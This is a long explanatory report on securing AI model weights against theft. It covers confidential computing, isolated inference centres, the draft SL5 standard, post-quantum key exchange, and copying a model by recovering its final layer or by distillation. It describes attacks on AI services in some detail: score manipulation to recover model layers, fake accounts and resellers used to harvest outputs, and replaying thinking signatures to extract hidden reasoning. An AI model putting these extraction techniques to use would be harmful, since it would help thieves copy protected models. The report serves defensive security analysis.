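Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design by Dhar and colleagues for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, addresses both the dependence on the main processor and the composition problem. The AI chip itself controls which memory the host can reach, and its firmware attests the sequence of tasks, so the developer doesn't have to trust the main processor. The researchers ran Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on it and reported minimal overhead. This is good evidence that an AI chip can protect itself without an enclave on the host, but weaker evidence that the design is secure, because only its inventors have tested it and it may have flaws that nobody has looked for.

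*CloakLM* needs no new hardware. It is a software system from the Georgia Institute of Technology that scrambles the arrangement of weights in a chip's memory. Programs for running models normally store weights in large, continuous blocks and read them in a predictable order, which lets a thief with a raw copy of the memory work out where each layer begins. The system disrupts this in three ways:

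- It regulates traffic between the main processor and the AI chip, so that an eavesdropper captures less of it.
- It shuffles the weights within and between layers, so that the order of reading doesn't reveal the model's structure.
- It scatters the weights across the chip's physical memory, so that a raw copy is a jumble of fragments.

The model's own software keeps a map of where everything is, so it can run normally. The researchers tested the system on Llama and Qwen models and reported that it ran nearly as fast as an unprotected model and strongly resisted eavesdropping and memory copying.

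If the fragments were 2 megabytes each, a 140-gigabyte model would be split into 70,000 pieces. A thief couldn't try every order, but he might not need to, because fragments of the same layer may have similar statistical patterns and he could test his guesses by checking whether the model's answers improve. He would also have unlimited time, since he would be working on his own copy. The researchers describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and the system offers no protection against someone who takes over the host's operating system or reads the map. The system is worth considering for rented machines that have no enclaves, and as extra protection on those that do, but a developer shouldn't treat scrambled weights as encrypted.

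Gekker and colleagues propose going further with a secure weight module (SWM), tamper-resistant hardware built specifically to hold weights. Banks already protect encryption keys with similar devices, called hardware security modules, which carry out calculations with a key without the key ever leaving the device.

Doing the same for a model is much harder. An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, but a module for a large model has to hold terabytes. If the module held only the weights and the AI chips were elsewhere, it would have to send the weights out at terabytes per second, exposing them again. An SWM would therefore probably have to be a sealed server or rack that contains the AI chips, takes in prompts and returns answers. Repairs would be awkward, since AI hardware fails often and a technician couldn't open the module without setting off its defences.

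The experts consulted for the agenda ranked confidential computing fourth and SWMs eighth in importance among AI security priorities. Neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness. The ranking of SWMs makes sense because engineers have yet to design and build one. An SWM might eventually offer the best protection against physical attack, but it isn't an option for developers who have dangerous models today.

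### If the encryption itself is weak

All of these enclave designs assume that encryption works. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of systems holding classified information to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is intended to withstand quantum computers. Such computers could one day break much of today's encryption. The NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

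The same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". That does not rule out an immediate but narrow threat, such as an attack that only a rich government can afford.

The public doesn't know which companies made the discoveries, which methods are affected or how much an attack would cost. The agencies haven't said whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. A NIST statement on 3 December named no affected algorithm and did not appear to address the private disclosures, according to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026).

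Many people confused the NSA's warning with research Anthropic had published two days earlier, in which unreleased Claude models found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Sabin (2026) explained in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that independent cryptographers had concluded this attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

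Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, offers the most detailed guess in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He thinks 256-bit elliptic curves, which help secure much of the internet's traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. He notes that the NSA told operators to look for these curves but did not list RSA, an older method, among the problems. The NSA also accepted a "hybrid" of old and new methods that it had previously advised against, which suggests haste. Because the NSA mentioned no big advance in quantum computers, he infers that the attack runs on ordinary ones.

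The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA does not approve any of the listed methods for classified systems, so it could have told operators to remove them without any new discovery. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one of the curves, P-256, was broken, but he added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Valsorda's reading is plausible, particularly because of the hybrid, but unconfirmed.

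If Valsorda is right, the danger to weights lies mainly in how computers exchange keys. Developers usually encrypt a large file with a fast cipher that uses one secret key, and nothing in his reading suggests that such ciphers are weak. But the key server has to send that key to the enclave, and the two often use elliptic curves to set up a secure channel. An eavesdropper who recorded both the encrypted weights and this exchange could later break the exchange, obtain the key and decrypt the model.

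Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryption devices from different suppliers in series between facilities, which guards against a flaw in one supplier's product. The second device might not help if both use the same weak mathematics, because an attacker can use the same method on each. The hybrid that Valsorda recommends combines an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method, so the attacker has to break two different kinds of mathematics.

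Attestation is also at risk because it depends on digital signatures. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* notes that the NSA's guidance covers firmware signatures and the hardware that anchors trust in a machine. Someone who could forge a manufacturer's signature could load altered firmware that the chip would accept as genuine. Keys and checks built into a chip may be impossible to update, so replacing them could mean replacing the chip. Developers should still replace their key exchanges first, because an eavesdropper could use a new attack on traffic recorded before the attack existed, while a forger could only use it to enter enclaves from then on.

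### Whether old weights are worth decrypting

Spies already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The strategy works well for medical records or the names of agents, which can stay sensitive for decades. There is no public case of anyone using it on model weights, so we can only infer whether it would work.

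Stolen weights lose value as other models catch up, so a rough estimate of what a thief gains is:

remaining head start = time until an open-weight equivalent appears − time until decryption

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that models with similar cyber skills become free to download after four to seven months. A thief who needed three months to decrypt stolen weights would therefore have them for one to four months before a similar model was free. A thief who needed two years could have downloaded a similar model 17 to 20 months earlier. So for most commercial models, decrypting the weights years later would probably give a thief little beyond some insight into how the developer built them.

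A restricted model's weights could still need protection after the model is outdated. If developers of open-weight models filter dangerous biology material out of their training data, an open equivalent may not appear for a long time, and an otherwise outdated model could still help someone make a weapon. Old weights could also contain private information from the training data. And if the developer builds later models from the same weights, a thief could study the old weights to find weaknesses in models still in use.

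Storing a recording of encrypted traffic costs a thief very little, and he may be able to pick out a transfer of weights by its size without reading any of it. The developer can change its keys and re-encrypt its own copies, but neither step protects what the thief has already recorded. US government agencies have until 2030 to move the key exchanges of their most important systems to post-quantum methods. A developer that followed this timetable could send several generations of models over vulnerable connections before then, so it should use a hybrid key exchange for weights now, or carry them between sites on encrypted drives.

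The undisclosed discoveries also give attackers a new reason to target AI companies. CBS News pointed out that thieves might steal any code-breaking methods the companies find. Such a method could fit in a short document, so an egress limit would barely delay its theft. The weights of the model that found it might be worth even more, because a thief could use them to look for other methods.

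## Isolated facilities and what they cost

Egress limits and encryption protect weights on machines that stay connected to the outside world. Isolation removes all or most of those connections, so an intruder on the internet has few or no network routes to the weights. Engineers use "isolation" for several arrangements that offer very different levels of protection.

### Segments, one-way links and air gaps

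Engineers segment a network by dividing it into parts and putting firewalls between them, which permit or block traffic according to rules. As the software vendor VIDIZMO points out, a firewalled network still has a physical route to the outside. An intruder who changes the rules, or finds a flaw in the firewall, can send data along that route.

A data diode uses hardware instead of rules to keep data moving in one direction. It typically has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a sensor at the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so an intruder there can't send data back through the fibre, whatever software he controls.

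A truly air-gapped facility has no cable or wireless link to any outside network. Data gets in or out only when somebody carries it, usually on a drive.

| Arrangement | Network route out | What a thief on the inside still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Segmented network | A cable guarded by rules | A flaw in the firewall, or a change to its rules |
| One-way link pointing inward | None through that link | Another link, or someone to carry the data |
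| Air gap | None | Someone to carry the data, or a hidden signal such as radio emissions |

The direction of a diode determines what it protects. If it points inward, a developer can send requests to a model but the weights can't leave by the same route. If it points outward, a power station can publish its readings but nobody can use the link to send commands to the turbines.

The strongest attackers can use infected USB devices to cross even an air gap, so isolated facilities still need guards, vetted staff and careful checks on every drive.

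### One request through a secure inference centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for an isolated site that only runs finished models. It aims for SL5, the security level meant to withstand top-priority state operations. The design combines strict partitioning, data diodes and mathematically verified rules for passing messages between partitions.

Suppose an emergency team asks such a centre how to contain a chemical leak. In a simplified version of the design, the request might travel like this:

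1. **Entry.** A computer outside the protected area checks who is asking, reduces the question to plain text and puts it into a fixed format.
2. **Inward diode.** The message crosses a one-way fibre. Nothing can return along it.
3. **Inner check.** A small, separate computer discards any message that breaks the format and passes the rest to the model.
4. **Processing.** The servers that hold the weights write an answer. They have no other connection to the outside.
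5. **Exit.** Another small computer checks the length and format of the answer, then sends it through an outward diode to a machine that delivers it to the team.

Partitioning limits what an intruder gains at each stage. An intruder who takes over the entry computer can read questions and send false ones, but can't reach the weights. The inner check has to withstand whatever the intruder sends, which is easier if it accepts only short, plain messages.

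The two diodes still form a loop, because data can go in through one and out through the other. An intruder who controlled the model's servers could hide pieces of the weights in its answers, and the outward diode would transmit them along with everything else. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cybersecurity and signals-intelligence agency, warns that a diode alone is not enough to protect such boundaries. The diodes do help, because all outgoing data must pass through one small exit, where the developer can cap the amount.

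A cap on outgoing data works well at an isolated centre with few users. If a centre sends 100,000 answers a day, each at most 4,000 bytes long, no more than 400 megabytes leave it daily. Even if every answer consisted entirely of stolen data, copying a 2-terabyte model would take almost 14 years. Copying a version compressed to 125 gigabytes would take about ten months, and users would notice the missing answers long before it finished.

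Diodes also complicate ordinary communication. Most internet connections rely on the receiver to confirm that each piece of data has arrived. A diode blocks that confirmation, so the sender may have to transmit everything more than once in case part of it gets lost. According to *Shedding Light on Cross Domain Solutions*, a diode ensures that data flows in only one direction, but the two sides may still need equipment to translate between their protocols.

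### What a proof can cover

RAND wants the most sensitive components verified with formal methods. Engineers write down an exact rule for a component and prove mathematically that its design obeys the rule for every possible input. Testing can't cover every input, because even a 64-byte message header has 2⁵¹² possible values.

Engineers might prove, for example, that the exit computer never sends more than 4,000 bytes per answer, or that no sequence of messages lets the inner check read the model's memory. These guarantees hold even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, as long as the attack works through the part of the system that the proof describes.

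A proof can't show that the engineers chose the right rule. If they forgot to limit the number of answers, an intruder could send an unlimited amount of data in valid messages. A proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as described, so it doesn't rule out a chip altered in the factory, and it can't stop a technician from smuggling data on a drive. It also can't show that a well-formed answer contains no hidden data, because that depends on what the words mean and why the model produced them.

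Proofs also become harder as components do more. *Composing Cross-Domain Solutions* (Gehani and Ciocarlie, 2012) observes that filters releasing information from more secret networks to less secret ones need formal verification, but that handling many kinds of content makes them so complex that verification becomes less and less practical. A centre that accepts only plain text is therefore much easier to verify than one that also accepts spreadsheets, images and video. This is one reason RAND's design keeps purpose-built features to a minimum.

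RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access among the constraints of isolated centres. A model in such a centre probably couldn't browse the web or work directly in a customer's files, which is how many people now use AI. Engineers couldn't quickly install a new feature or replace a failed chip. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that they won't suit general use.

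RAND says developers can build these centres today with proven technologies. In 2024 it thought nobody could yet reach SL5, and in May 2025 Thiergart's talk *Security* still listed as an open question whether inference could continue at that level. The new claim is encouraging, but it covers only the individual technologies. RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, and only attacks on a working centre could show whether the technologies are secure together.

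### The SL5 Standard

RAND's centre runs finished models, while the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also covers making them. Members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the draft. The group's technical track has about 100 people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed, though the acknowledgements don't imply that they endorse it.

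Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an OC5 attacker, the top class on RAND's scale. They mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating AI research and would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Isolation is more practical for such a developer because it has fewer outside users to serve.

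The design has two layers. The developer does all its work with protected models on an outer network, which has no connection to any outside network. Inside it are "Weight Enclaves", groups of machines that work directly on the weights. Unlike the enclaves inside a chip, these contain whole machines, and the draft leaves open whether each should have its own racks, room or building. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send requests to a model in a Weight Enclave, but hardware limits how much data can come back.

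Only the outer network is air-gapped, although the draft describes both layers that way. A Weight Enclave has a limited connection to the network around it, so an intruder already on the outer network faces an egress limit.

The first version came out in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues updated it on 4 June, and it now has 43 controls in ten families from the NIST catalogue:

| Family | Example of what the draft requires |
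|---|---|
| Access control | Two people approve any operation on protected weights |
| Configuration management | Only tested and signed software runs in a Weight Enclave |
| Identification and authentication | AI chips prove their identity to each other before exchanging data |
| Physical and environmental protection | Interlocking double doors at every entrance |
| Programme management | One insider-threat programme across security, legal and personnel teams |
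| Personnel security | Five levels of vetting, according to access |
| System and services acquisition | Contracts for AI chips specify their security features |
| Supply chain risk management | Staff test a sample of chips before accepting delivery |
| System and communications protection | Hardware limits the data leaving a Weight Enclave |
| System and information integrity | Chips refuse firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed |

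SL5 would require more than these controls. The draft focuses on measures that need years of preparation, and the complete version is meant to build on the controls that the US Department of Defense uses for secret data in the cloud.

### What has to start years ahead

Thiergart and colleagues base their requirements for buildings on the rooms where US officials handle the most closely held intelligence. A "Red Zone" is soundproofed, has unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, and has no windows unless safety rules require them. Staff can't bring in phones or other wireless devices or make video calls, and the rooms have no cameras or microphones.

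The racks that hold protected models need shielding that cuts electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Adding this to a finished data centre is difficult, so the developer has to plan it before construction.

The developer's own security chief would certify these rooms. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much assurance this gives compared with government accreditation. A security chief under pressure to open a delayed building has a reason to be lenient.

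Chips take even longer to change than buildings because their security features have to be part of the original design. A developer that first asks for a security feature after the chips are on sale has to wait for another generation of chips.

Finding trusted staff may be the hardest part. The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. All applicants fill in a private version of the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances, and the top two levels also require interviews with applicants and their referees. People at higher levels must report foreign contacts and travel, and those at the highest level also face restrictions on later employment.

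Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. Keeping two people there around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time staff, not counting cover for holidays and sickness.

The larger difficulty is that every desk with network access must also be inside a Red Zone. Read literally, this rule requires a developer with 500 researchers on the network either to vet all 500 to the top level or to escort anyone not vetted to that level all day. But the top level is meant for the few people who look after the weights. A workable version will probably need a category of researcher who can use the network unescorted without having custody of the weights.

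Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a state. A company can't see government intelligence files, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors staff. In her talk, Thiergart argued that government clearances are too slow for the industry, which also employs many foreign nationals in important technical jobs. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities, which could spread some of this work across companies.

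### Being ready within six months

Few developers would accept these restrictions before they thought they needed them, so the task force aims to let developers activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* earlier gave the target as three to six months.

Six months is too short to do all the work from the beginning. Suppose, for illustration, that shielded buildings take two years, suitable chips three years and vetting nine months. A developer that started everything on the day it decided to proceed would finish in three years. To finish within six months of the decision, it would need to have started on the chips 30 months before the decision, the buildings 18 months before and the vetting three months before. To have SL5 running at the end of 2028, it would need to have started on the chips at the start of 2026.

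Preparing in advance lets the developer delay the restrictions, but the developer has to pay for rooms and people it may never use. As with SL3, it also has to decide before a dangerous model exists, or the weights will be kept in the old, weaker facility for six months.

The six-month changeover is a goal that nobody has yet demonstrated. A developer could test it by moving one small team and an older model into a finished Red Zone and timing how long it takes.

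The timetable may also be too slow. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology expects automated AI research to arrive before SL5 on the current path. If both are right, the model that Thiergart and colleagues most want to protect will spend at least a year in a less secure building.

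### Why training is harder to isolate

A finished model doesn't change, so the developer can test its software once, carry the weights into the facility on an encrypted drive, and then exchange only short questions and answers. Training involves constant change, which conflicts with isolation in four ways.

Researchers work by trial and error, changing code, running it and looking at the result, often many times a day. Thiergart and colleagues would prohibit interactive coding in a Weight Enclave and require every program there to be tested and signed. They would allow quicker experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, including experiments with code that AI models have written and no human has fully reviewed, but only on confined machines with few privileges.

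The code also depends on a great deal of outside software. An engineer with internet access can install a new package in seconds. On an isolated network, somebody has to fetch the package and everything it depends on, inspect it all and carry it in, then repeat this for each update. Skipping updates saves work but leaves known flaws in place.

Training data creates a similar burden on a much larger scale. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all external data in a separate staging area and screen it for material planted to corrupt a model. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens would contain 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the screening software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would have 1.5 million harmless documents to read. At a minute each, that would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. The draft allows reviewers to check a sample instead, but Thiergart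 and colleagues also admit that no available screening is good enough against sophisticated attackers.

The largest models may need more chips than one site can hold, so developers want to train across several. But each Weight Enclave must stay within one facility, and any transfer above its outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. For a trillion-parameter model, each exchange of updates between two sites could total about 2 terabytes. A van can deliver the drives in a day, while sending the same data over a 10 Mbit/s link would take 18.5 days.

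A daily delivery is still very slow for training. If each site updated its copy of the weights every ten seconds, it would make 8,640 updates between deliveries, and the copies would diverge. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by drive as a speculative possibility for one kind of training. They say that training across sites may otherwise be infeasible, and have asked for evidence on whether long-distance links could ever be safe enough to lift the restriction.

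### What isolation costs in speed

Most people in the field agree that isolation slows research, but few have measured by how much. Thiergart said in 2025 that splitting up information as strictly as secret US government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She also said hardly any leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. She knows the companies well, but offered no measurements. *Securing AI from exfiltration* says that security teams at AI developers want more protection without slowing development, but it gives no figures either.

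Protecting ideas would add to the burden. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that keeping algorithmic insights from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and separate supply chains. They would also limit where anyone can see a complete insight. Researchers often make progress by combining what different teams have learned, so this restriction could be a greater burden than any physical barrier, but its effect would be very hard to measure.

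The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which in early 2026 began planning a small imitation of a research environment under extreme security. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it was to include isolated networks, physical controls and "green lines", its name for limited remote connections. One purpose was to find out how much these measures would reduce productivity.

On 5 May, Anthropic postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September and moved people to more immediate security work. It also said that initial discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. Anthropic's opinion is informed, since it would have to do the work. But the opinion rested on discussions held before the prototype existed, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to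 find isolation impractical.

By 19 October, Anthropic had built the prototype, looked into which systems would take longest to change, listed the controls it would need and begun introducing some of them into its real systems. It had spent most of its effort running workloads in prototype environments to test how much they reduced productivity. Anthropic also planned to put inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future".

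That plan is consistent with the doubts Anthropic raised in May, which it hasn't withdrawn. It fits the view that running a model in isolation is feasible well before training one there. But the company has published no productivity figure, and the tests left out most of the physical controls, so they may miss the time people lose to escorts, locked doors and working without a phone. Tools in a first prototype are also usually clumsy, and some of the delay they cause would disappear with use.

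| Claimed cost | Basis | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slower work on an isolated network | Anthropic's prototype | Tested on a small scale, with no published result |
| Isolated networks infeasible within one to two years | Anthropic's initial discussions | Asserted |
| Prohibitive losses from splitting up information | Thiergart's knowledge of the companies | Asserted |
| Slow transfers between sites | Size of the weights and speed of the link | Calculated |
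| Buildings, chips and vetted staff | Requirements in the SL5 draft | No estimate in the draft |

Isolation would probably slow short experiments the most. If an experiment takes an hour and each new version of the code needs four hours for approval, a researcher who works on one idea at a time can complete eight experiments in a 40-hour week instead of 40. The same approval adds about half a per cent to a training run that lasts a month. A developer could therefore isolate its largest runs with fairly little delay and let researchers test ideas on small, less valuable models elsewhere, though this would protect the weights better than the ideas.

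In a competitive market, even a moderate slowdown can erase most of a developer's lead. If isolation reduced productivity by 20%, a 12-month project would take 15 months. Epoch AI estimates that the best closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones, so the developer would lose three-quarters of that lead. If theft would erase the whole lead and isolation were certain to prevent it, a developer that cared only about its lead would choose isolation only if it thought theft was more than 75% likely. The case for isolating training therefore has to rest mostly on the harm a stolen model could do to other people, which the developer doesn't bear in full.

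Isolating inference is much easier to justify, particularly for a restricted model with a few hundred approved organisations as users. They would get slower service and fewer features, but the developer's research could continue at its normal pace. However, the weights would come from a training cluster with weaker protection, where a thief could copy them before they reached the isolated building. The developer would need to guard that cluster closely during the final weeks of training, then move the weights and erase every checkpoint left behind.

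## Copying a model without stealing its weights

Isolated buildings, encryption and egress limits all protect files. An outsider may be able to get some of a model's value without touching those files, by using the model as a customer would or by learning how its developers built it. "Model theft" can mean any of three things:

| Act | What the attacker needs | What he ends up with |
|---|---|---|
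| Taking the weights | A way into a machine that holds them | The whole model, identical to the original |
| Recovering weights from answers | Customer access that includes detailed scores | So far, one layer of the model |
| Distillation | Customer access, many questions and a model of his own to train | A different model with some of the same abilities |

An egress limit works only against someone taking the weights. The other two methods use answers that the developer meant to send.

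### Recovering part of a model from its answers

In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that ordinary customers could recover the last layer of some commercial models by using a few extra numbers included in the models' answers. Providers have since changed the features that made this possible.

Before a language model picks a token, it condenses its calculations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a large table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

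scores = W × hidden state

A model might have 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but a hidden width of only 1,024. It calculates a score for each token from those 1,024 numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

Suppose, for example, that a tiny model calculates three scores from two hidden numbers. The three scores for each prompt can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. All the points lie on one flat sheet, however many prompts someone tries. A sheet has two dimensions, so an outsider who sees only the points can tell that the hidden width is two.

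For a real model, the researchers collected lists of scores for many prompts and counted how many lists were independent, meaning no combination of the others could reproduce them. If the hidden width is 1,024, the count stops rising at 1,024, even after thousands of prompts. The sheet's position also reveals W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

OpenAI returned scores only for the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers boosted a few tokens at a time into the top group and calculated their original scores. For less than $20, they recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, with hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

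OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response. OpenAI, for example, stopped customers' boosts from affecting the scores it returned.

Even a complete success would give a thief very little of a large model. If a trillion-parameter model had a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a hidden width of 16,000, its last layer would contain 3.2 billion parameters, about 0.3% of the total. The method doesn't recover the earlier layers, because the calculations between them are not simple multiplications. The attack did more damage by revealing the models' hidden widths, which the companies had not published.

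### How distillation works

Distillation copies what a model does instead of the numbers inside it. The model that answers the questions is the teacher, and the model that learns from the answers is the student. A company that wanted to copy a rival's coding skills might proceed like this:

1. **Collect questions.** It gathers programming tasks, perhaps from its own customers' requests.
2. **Ask the teacher.** It sends the tasks to the rival's model and saves the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
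3. **Clean the answers.** It discards refusals, duplicates and programs that don't work.
4. **Train the student.** It adjusts its own model's weights until the model tends to write what the teacher wrote.
5. **Grade the student.** It may ask the teacher to mark the student's new attempts, and use the marks for further training.

In the fourth step, the training algorithm measures the student's error on each token:

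error = −log(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 10%, the error is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 80%, the error falls to 0.22. The algorithm reduces the error through many small adjustments over millions of tokens.

A developer distilling its own model can also train the student on the teacher's scores for the tokens the teacher didn't output. These scores carry more information than the text alone. Outsiders usually see only the text, so hiding the scores makes distillation harder and also blocks the attack by Carlini and colleagues.

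Most distillation is legitimate. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate, and academics often distil commercial models for research. Just Security argued that the campaigns disclosed in February 2026 were adversarial because the people behind them used fraudulent accounts and deliberately got around the developers' defences.

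### What the copy inherits

The student model learns from the teacher's answers without receiving its weights or architecture, so it may miss abilities that the questions never drew out. A small student may also be unable to learn everything a large teacher can do. Copying a model this way also requires chips, engineers and a reasonably good model to start from.

The student can still learn more than the questions cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own experiments, distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic's explanation was that general reasoning improves performance on almost every task. This is plausible, but the company gave no test scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect is.

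The copy doesn't include the teacher's filters and monitoring, just as stolen weights don't. If the copier discards every refusal in the third step, the student also has no refusals to learn from.

The teacher's reasoning is particularly valuable to copiers. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A student trained on these steps can learn the teacher's method for solving hard problems, which is difficult to infer from final answers alone. Developers therefore hide the full reasoning, and copiers try to recover it.

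### The campaigns

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

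The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also used "transfer stations", resellers that pass on requests and conceal where they came from. If a provider blocked one path, software automatically switched to another.

Anthropic published its own figures the same month. It blamed seven Chinese developers, five of which are also in the advisory, and gave totals for five of them:

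| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Main method, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Told Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passed on requests from selected users of coding tools |
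| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, four-fifths of them Alibaba's. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese developers of making 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

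The other two companies show why closing accounts isn't enough. SenseTime bought conversations that resellers had recorded, so some of its training data came from other people's use of Claude. MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company, and Anthropic infers that it did so to collect such conversations.

The campaigns also exposed other people's secrets. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. The requests included an engineer's internal code, with working passwords for several large Chinese companies.

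### How strong the evidence is

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide, and said American companies extensively distil Chinese models, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also objected to the geographical restrictions in American companies' terms of use, but did not address the alleged fake accounts. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to its own technological strength. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, according to its article *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

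The evidence that heavy copying took place is fairly strong. Anthropic can see the accounts, prompts and timing of requests to its service, and it described specific methods in detail. OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek and others in February, according to congressional testimony by Mahmood. But Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and no independent investigator has published a check of their logs. The agencies' advisory may also rely partly on the developers' records, in which case it is not fully independent confirmation.

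ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) explained that the advisory includes technical signs to help providers recognise distillation. These signs don't let the public verify who was behind a particular campaign.

One passage in the advisory also gets its dates wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions.

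There is much less evidence of how far distillation improved the Chinese models. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that it is the core of the companies' development. The number of requests isn't enough to establish this, because not every request produces a new training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. To measure the benefit, someone would have to train the same student model with and without the copied answers and compare the results.

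The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and they cite analysts who put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

The evidence of official involvement is weaker still. The Next Web noted that the agencies allege only that officials probably knew about the distillation, not that they directed it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has nonetheless threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property.

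### What the defences achieve

Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, so someone trying to copy the model gets the conclusions but fewer of the steps. Developers can also rewrite the text an agent produces between tool calls, such as running a program or a search. That text often explains what the agent plans to do next, so it can reveal much of the reasoning that a summary leaves out.

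Hidden reasoning can still leak. Claude needs to refer to its earlier reasoning in a long conversation, so Anthropic gives the customer a coded reference to it, called a thinking signature. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from altering the instructions, tools and messages that come before Claude's reasoning, which is a common way to make the model reveal it.

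Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* on 26 October that the security company Xint had found a comparable weakness in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long session so that a model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Xint's finding does not show that a rival had used the method.

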